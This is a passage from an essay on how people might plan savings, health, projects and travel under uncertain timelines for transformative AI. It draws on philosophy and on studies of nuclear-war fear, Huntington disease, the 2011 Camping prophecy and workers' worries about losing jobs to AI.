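| 35 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 65 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The habit loses more than half its value for the 35-year-old and becomes slightly more valuable for the 65-year-old. The medicine would have to add about 900 years, rather than 50, to restore the habit's full value for the 35-year-old. Someone who believes in lives that long has a strong reason for caution at any age, but the earlier objection to relying on million-year lives applies too.

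The second argument also holds only if the person can get the treatment and might die before it arrives. It therefore favours precautions against death in the next ten or twenty years, such as treating high blood pressure or driving carefully, over precautions against slow damage that medicine might later repair. The contributor with the mouth guard had stopped caring about the risk of dying from Covid or in a car, because their life now seemed worth less on average. That follows if AI will probably kill everyone soon, but if it may instead bring much longer lives, a fatal crash in 2028 would take away far more than it would have before.

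### Whether long projects still matter

The worry that a doomed child's happiness would be meaningless has a counterpart in philosophy. In his 2012 lectures *The Afterlife*, which became the 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean other people living on after one's own death. He asks people to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. In a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but humanity has become infertile.

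Scheffler thinks that in either case people would stop valuing much of what they do. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists medical research, political activism, protecting the environment and having children among the activities affected, and possibly even art and the pleasures of food and sex. Everyone now alive will eventually die, yet few people despair over that. Scheffler concludes that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

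Scheffler also argues that merely believing in humanity's future would not be enough. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* recounts his example of a powerful being who could either restore that future or give everyone a drug that made them falsely believe in it. He expects that people would not regard the two as equally good.

The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt reply that this reveals less unselfishness than it seems to. People have a selfish reason to want humanity to continue if their own lives would otherwise feel pointless, and a few more generations might be enough to prevent that. The Boston Review essay adds that something can be necessary for everything we value, as oxygen is, without mattering more than those things. Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive both scenarios. Some work, such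 as nursing, clearly keeps its point, because relieving a patient's pain helps the patient whether or not anyone is alive a century later.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Death and the Afterlife* notes that Scheffler's conclusion depends on the assumption that people would react to humanity's approaching end with apathy and despair. His scenarios also make that end certain, whereas the threat from AI is uncertain. Suppose a project is worth 4 for the pleasure of doing it and another 6 if humanity survives to benefit. With a 20% chance of extinction, it is worth 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.8, which is a reason to value the project slightly less but carry on. But Scheffler says that we value things against a background in which we take humanity's future for granted. If doubt alone destroys that background, the project is worth only 4 to the person doing it. The forum accounts suggest that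 doubt affects people differently. One contributor, who saw a decent chance of dying within ten years, found it "very motivational", returned to a former partner and learned to write new kinds of software.

A long project can also lose its point if humanity survives, because AI may finish it first. If AI finds a cure in 2035, a researcher who wanted patients to be cured should be delighted, but one who wanted to find the cure personally will be disappointed. For the second researcher, the survival probability from the book example is a better guide than the chance of extinction. For this reason, one programmer started writing short stories immediately, while human writing still had a chance of being worth reading.

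### An unhurried life

Sarah, who wrote the defence of slowness quoted earlier, describes living in two worlds. In the "Fast World", everything will change within a few years, and she can stand to think that way for only minutes or hours at a time. In the "Slow World", there is always next year. She admits living in the Slow World is a form of denial but recommends it anyway, even to people who have to work on AI risk in the Fast World.

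One of her reasons is that expecting a catastrophe can make other people's efforts look pitiful, as if commuters and joggers were swimmers unaware of an approaching tsunami. Another is that a sense of scarcity leads people to spend money or drink impulsively and later regret it. She also prefers a quiet life, with coffee in bed on Sundays and the same pub every other weekend.

Wise leans the other way, towards being "more grasshopper, less ant". She wants more hugs and more travel for her children, even when it means missing school. Hugs are free, but travel uses money that could be spent on something else later. Suppose someone can take a trip now or in ten years, and savings earn 3% a year above inflation. If there is a 25% chance that transformative AI is fatal when it arrives, there is a 14% chance that the later trip never happens. Waiting would leave an extra 34% of the trip's price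 to spend on other things, so going now is better if the trip is worth more than about 2.1 times its price. If the chance of a fatal arrival is 50%, any trip worth its price is better taken now. For the contributor who was planning a long-postponed trip to Thailand, partly because of shorter timelines, the trip may well be worth more than 2.1 times its price, but a routine weekend away probably isn't.

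Such a trip fits easily into a slow life, so Sarah's advice and Wise's conflict less than they seem to. A harder problem is that Sarah wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can, which resembles taking Scheffler's drug. The delusion does little harm on an ordinary Sunday, but it is more dangerous when an opportunity is disappearing. One reclusive contributor felt increasingly troubled by the thought of dying before 40 and considered leaving their parents' house, but had not done so. After another reader reminded them that time had passed, they reported staying on a friend's farm and feeling healthier. A 37-year-old who wants a child also needs to consider how much time is left, whether or not AI is coming.

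## How people behave when they expect the future to be cut short

People who describe their choices on a forum are unusual, so their accounts are weak evidence of how most people act when they expect to have less time. Researchers have better evidence from people who feared nuclear war, people at risk of a fatal inherited disease, followers of a preacher who predicted the date of Judgment Day, and workers who fear losing their jobs to AI.

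### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The economist Joel Slemrod proposed in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982) that fear of nuclear war had reduced American saving, because people who may not live to spend their money have less reason to save it. He measured the threat by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Doomsday Clock, which reflects the views of experts rather than households.

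Opinion polls were a better measure. Gallup's institutes asked people in up to 33 countries to rate, from 0 to 10, the chance of a world war within ten years. In 1986, 49% of Americans put the chance at 50% or more, compared with 15% of people in Japan. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1988) compared such answers with private saving rates in twenty mostly rich OECD countries from 1981 to 1984. He adjusted for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men still worked. Where the share of people expecting a world war was 10 percentage points higher, the saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. His 1990 version, which covers nineteen countries, gives the same figure.

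This effect is too large to take literally. If only the extra 10% of people changed their behaviour, and they had average incomes, each would have to cut their saving rate by 41 percentage points. Most of these countries saved between 10% and 20% of their income, so a typical frightened person would have had to spend far more than they earned. A high share of frightened people may also mean that everyone else was somewhat more afraid, which would spread the effect across more people, but the effect would still be very large.

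The estimate also depends on giving populous countries more weight. When Slemrod counted every country equally, the effect fell to 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.0, so chance could easily explain it. With only twenty countries, other causes are hard to rule out. A country where people can borrow easily may save little for that reason and also happen to be pessimistic about war. People in different countries may also have meant different things by "world war". Slemrod mentions that Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey had found no consistent link between fear of war and national saving in several advanced countries.

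Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, as opposed to drawing down their savings, and they planned to save less. The link remained after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. But money troubles may make someone both save less and be more pessimistic, and a survey can't measure every such factor.

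*Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings* (Russett et al., 1994) followed the United States over time instead of comparing countries, and found that expecting war lowered saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it fairly believable that fear of war reduced saving, though not by as much as the comparison of countries suggests.

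The result from the nuclear studies applies best to people who mainly expect AI to kill everyone. By the early 1980s, about 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, so most had no reason to save for its aftermath. The studies don't test how people behave when they expect to lose their wages to AI but keep their property.

Fear of war changed most people's lives very little in other ways. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and calculated that people's answers implied about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet they seldom worried about it, and she summarized their actions as "Most people do nothing." This does not contradict the evidence on saving, because she was looking at political activity and preparations for survival. A person can save a little less without believing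 that they can affect whether war comes.

The people who did act believed they could make a difference. Antinuclear campaigners thought war could be prevented but not survived, while people who built shelters thought it could be survived but not prevented. Fear alone did not last. The television drama *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear attack, made Americans think more about nuclear war when it aired in November 1983, but the effect faded within several weeks. Alarm after a striking AI release may fade as quickly, so an automatic precaution, such as a monthly transfer to savings, is more likely to last than one that depends on staying frightened.

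### Learning that life will be short

Huntington disease allows a cleaner comparison than nuclear war, because chance decides who gets it. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. Symptoms usually begin between 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Since 1993, people have been able to learn with certainty from a blood test whether they will develop the disease. A 25-year-old carrier without symptoms can expect to stay healthy until about 45 and live to about 60.

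*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2012) compares people who were tested for the Huntington's disease mutation before they were 30 and had no symptoms. Of those who learned that they carried the mutation, 36% completed a bachelor's degree, compared with 66% of those who learned that they didn't. The two groups had been equally likely to finish secondary school. There was no such gap among people who took the test after their education was over, which suggests that the news itself made the difference.

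Few people take the test, so the researchers also compared people by when their symptoms began. Those whose symptoms started between 17 and 24 were 14 percentage points less likely to begin college than people who had none by 35, and 33 points less likely to complete it. Those whose symptoms started between 25 and 30 were just as likely to begin but 14 points less likely to finish. People with symptoms in their twenties were also about 27 points less likely to train for promotion. Early symptoms might have made studying harder, but scores on tests of mental ability declined very little in the first few years.

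Carriers also took less care of their health. Among people who had taken the test and had ever smoked, 62.5% of carriers still smoked, compared with 34.5% of non-carriers. We would expect this if people who foresee a short life put less effort into habits whose benefits come in old age.

Some people studied even though they had almost no career ahead of them. About 10% of those whose symptoms began earliest completed a degree, while practically none took training for promotion. Oster and colleagues suggest that people pursue education partly for its own sake.

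In the study published in 2013, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey estimated that the elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, meaning that a 10% shorter life expectancy would lead about 10% fewer people to go to college. In the 2012 version, they estimated 0.40 for completing college, so the size of the response is much less certain than its direction. The participants were volunteers, mostly recruited through doctors and relatives, and may have been unusually engaged with the disease.

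In the example forecast, a student's expected years of earning the graduate premium fall from 40 to 11.5. If students responded to that as people do to a shorter life expectancy, an elasticity of 1 would cut attendance by about 70%, and one of 0.4 would cut it by about 40%. American enrolment has hardly changed. The extrapolation is very rough, because a carrier knows that their life will be short, while a student can only suspect that their career may be. But the gap between the predicted and actual changes in enrolment is so wide that most prospective students evidently aren't acting on such a forecast.

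### Preferring not to know

Someone with a short timeline is in a similar position to a person at risk of Huntington disease who hasn't taken the test, since neither knows how long they have. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011) uses a study that followed 1,001 such people in the United States and Canada for up to ten years. Fewer than 10% took the test, although it cost only a few hundred dollars. When asked why they hadn't, 60% said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason, and only 20% said the same of the expense.

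Most participants underestimated their risk. At each visit, an examiner looked for signs of the disease but did not tell them the result. Among those the examiner was at least 99% sure had the disease, the average participant put the chance at 52%, and 11% thought there was no chance.

People who did not know whether they carried the mutation also made decisions as if they were healthy. Known carriers were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not carry it. People who did not know retired at the same rate as non-carriers, even when their symptoms indicated a risk of 90% or more, though one might expect their rate to fall between the two. Known carriers were also more likely to marry and to have a pregnancy, perhaps because they brought these plans forward, though that group was small.

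Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people gain from looking forward to a good future. Good health is worth 1 and illness 0. A plan that turns out not to suit the person's health loses L, as when someone puts off retirement until they are too ill to enjoy it. The pleasure of anticipation comes first and has a weight of δ compared with what happens later. People who don't know their status can believe what they like, but they have to act on that belief. If the true risk is p, someone who believes that they are healthy gets

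δ + (1 − p) − pL.

The δ is the pleasure of expecting good health, and the rest is what they can really expect. A person who takes the test, at a cost of C, avoids the wrong plan but can look forward to good health only if they are going to have it. They get

(1 + δ)(1 − p) − C.

The test is therefore worth taking only if

p(L − δ) > C.

If δ is larger than L, the person should refuse even a free test. For example, if the risk is 50%, L is 0.4 and δ is 0.5, staying optimistic is worth 0.80 and a free test is worth 0.75. In this model, the same person would keep living as if healthy until the risk reached about 94%.

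After fitting the model to their data, the researchers calculated that making the test free would raise testing only from 5% to 10%. The fit isn't perfect, because optimists in the model put their risk at zero, while participants' average answers stayed around 40% to 50%. Another model, based on wishful thinking, would explain the behaviour about as well.

In the model, these people are not making a mistake, and forcing them to take the test would make them worse off. This is a serious argument for the "Slow World" described in the previous section, but its strength depends on how much a better plan could achieve. Nothing slows Huntington disease, so knowing about it brings limited benefits. A worker who accepts that AI may end their wages can save or learn another trade, which makes L larger and optimism less attractive. The worker can also take the precaution once and then think about something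 else, since no test can end the uncertainty about AI and permanently spoil the anticipation.

### When the date seems certain

Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, taught that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy the world five months later. Sarno (2021) estimates in *May 21st Movement* that Camping had perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 dedicated followers.

In the two weeks before the predicted date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, tested how firmly some of Camping's followers believed his prediction. Outside his Bible study, they offered people a choice between $5 immediately and various sums, up to $500, in four weeks. A believer would expect money to be useless by then. Participants marked each sum they would rather wait for. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether these choices would count. If so, they drew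 one of the sums at random and paid either that sum or the $5, according to what the participant had marked, so nobody could gain by misstating their preferences.

The comparison group came from a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day but do not name a date for it.

| | Camping's followers | Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 23 | 29 |
| Smallest later sum they would accept, median | $500 | $7 |
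| Smallest later sum they would accept, average | $487 | About $20 |

Nearly all the followers preferred $5 at once to any of the later sums, so the $500 in the table is only a lower limit. Only one would have accepted less than $500, and that person wanted $200. The Adventists, who expected the world to go on, wanted a median of $7 to wait four weeks. If the followers were equally patient, those who turned down $500 were at least 1 − 7/500, or 98.6%, sure of the date. Raising the chance that their choice would count from 6% to 50% made no noticeable difference.

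The sample was very small, and the experiment can't show whether the followers would have turned down $5 million. Some of the strictest believers refused to take part because it seemed too much like gambling or working on the Sabbath, so the group as a whole was probably at least as certain as the sample.

Some followers gave up far more than $500. A journalist got to know about a dozen of them for Religion Dispatches' *A Year After the Non-Apocalypse*. One young engineer had left a job he loved, and another follower had spent most of his retirement savings, well over half a million dollars, on newspaper advertisements and a painted motorhome. Camping had advised people not to make rash decisions, according to Sarno, but his radio network spent so heavily that it went deep into debt.

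Augenblick and colleagues collected 1,538 posts from the group's online forum, covering the month before the predicted day and the month after. On the day itself, followers began looking for a new date within hours. The moderator suggested that the event would come after midnight in Jerusalem, and when that passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had left out daylight saving time. The revisions continued until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place. After October had also passed, he wrote to his followers that "we were wrong about the timing" (KQED, *Harold Camping Says Oops, My Bad; Full Text of Letter to Followers*).

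In the journalist's experience, people who had given up less were more likely to drop the belief and return to normal life, while those who had risked almost everything looked for another explanation. This is a reason besides money to avoid irreversible choices, because someone who has made one may find it harder to judge later evidence fairly.

Given their beliefs, the followers' spending was close to reasonable. In the earlier two-period saving model with log utility, someone who sees a 1.4% chance of needing savings should put aside only about 1.4% of their income. The followers' mistake was being 98.6% sure they wouldn't need savings. Their example shows how certainty about the future can affect spending, but the failure of a prophecy based on Bible numerology isn't evidence about whether AI forecasts are right.

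Camping's followers also had an incentive to be certain. In Augenblick and colleagues' model, only people who believe completely can be saved, so a believer who admits to a 2% doubt loses that chance. People gain nothing similar from being certain about AI, except perhaps among friends who are also certain.

AI forecasters can look like the people on the forum because they also change their dates, but the forecasts described earlier gave probabilities for later dates and moved in both directions before any deadline had passed. A household that writes down its own probabilities can check whether it is revising them in the same way. Memory is not a safe substitute for a written record. The young engineer, for example, told the journalist that the date was 100% certain and later maintained that he had never claimed to be sure.

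### Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI

Evidence about AI itself is newer and less direct. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses two waves of a national survey, from December 2024 and December 2025, each covering about 1,300 US household heads. Among those with jobs, the percentage who expected to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%.

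In the study, workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share, after allowing for income, age, recent saving and other differences. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people saved as a precaution against losing their jobs.

Chapleau and colleagues emphasise financial strain as the reason workers worried about AI expected to save less. People need spare money to save as a precaution, and worried workers may already have been in difficulty or have expected to be soon. In 2025 about 41% of workers could not afford everything they had bought the year before. Of these, 35% expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of the rest. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated effect of worrying about AI became slightly smaller and less precise. Workers who were both worried about AI and unable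 to afford the previous year's purchases were the most likely to expect to save less.

Timing may also matter. A worker who expects to keep their job until 2030 has years to build up savings, while one who expects to lose it next spring will soon be living on whatever they have saved. Both may be planning sensibly, but only the second will expect to save less in the coming year.

In 2024, worried workers were roughly 15 points more likely than unworried workers to expect to save less. In 2025, the share of worried workers who expected this was about the same, but the share of unworried workers had risen by 10 points, which narrowed the gap to about 5. Rising prices and general pessimism may therefore explain more of the recent change than AI does.

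The survey measured how much people expected to save, not how much they later saved. It also separated saving from investing, so a worker who planned to move money from a savings account into shares could count as saving less. Its questions were about losing a job, not about the end of work or of humanity. The survey is therefore poor evidence that Americans have stopped saving because they expect transformative AI. It better supports the conclusion that the people with the most reason to build up a reserve often can't, which makes advice to do so less useful.

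### Two opposite errors

One error is to act as if the risk were absent. Carrying on as usual can be the right choice when the risk is low or no precaution would help, so unchanged behaviour alone does not prove this error. The evidence is stronger when the risk rises and behaviour stays the same. For example, people whose symptoms made Huntington disease almost certain still retired no earlier than non-carriers.

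The opposite error is to act as if the date were certain. Camping's followers made this error when they treated 22 May as a day that would not matter. The person described earlier who spends all their savings by the end of 2028 would make it too.

Ignoring a likely early arrival can do about as much harm as treating an unlikely one as certain. With the invented payoffs from the earlier comparison of policies, a person who ignores a 90% chance of early arrival does worse by 6.2 than if they had acted on it fully. A person who treats a 20% chance as certain does worse by 6.4 than if they had ignored it.

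Outsiders can't easily tell which error a person is making, if any. A worker who saves nothing may be ignoring the danger, may be sure that money will soon be useless, or may have no money left at the end of the month. Only workers in the first two situations need to reconsider their forecast.

People can use a version of the question put to Camping's followers to check whether their choices match their forecast. Suppose someone can have $100 at the end of 2026 or a larger sum, adjusted for inflation, at the end of 2029. They could invest the $100 at 3% a year above inflation, and they believe money will be useless once transformative AI arrives. The example forecast gives a 74% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2029, so they should wait for any sum above about $148. Someone who would wait for $110 is acting as if there were almost no risk, while someone who would insist on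 $1,000 is acting as if arrival by 2029 had an 89% chance.
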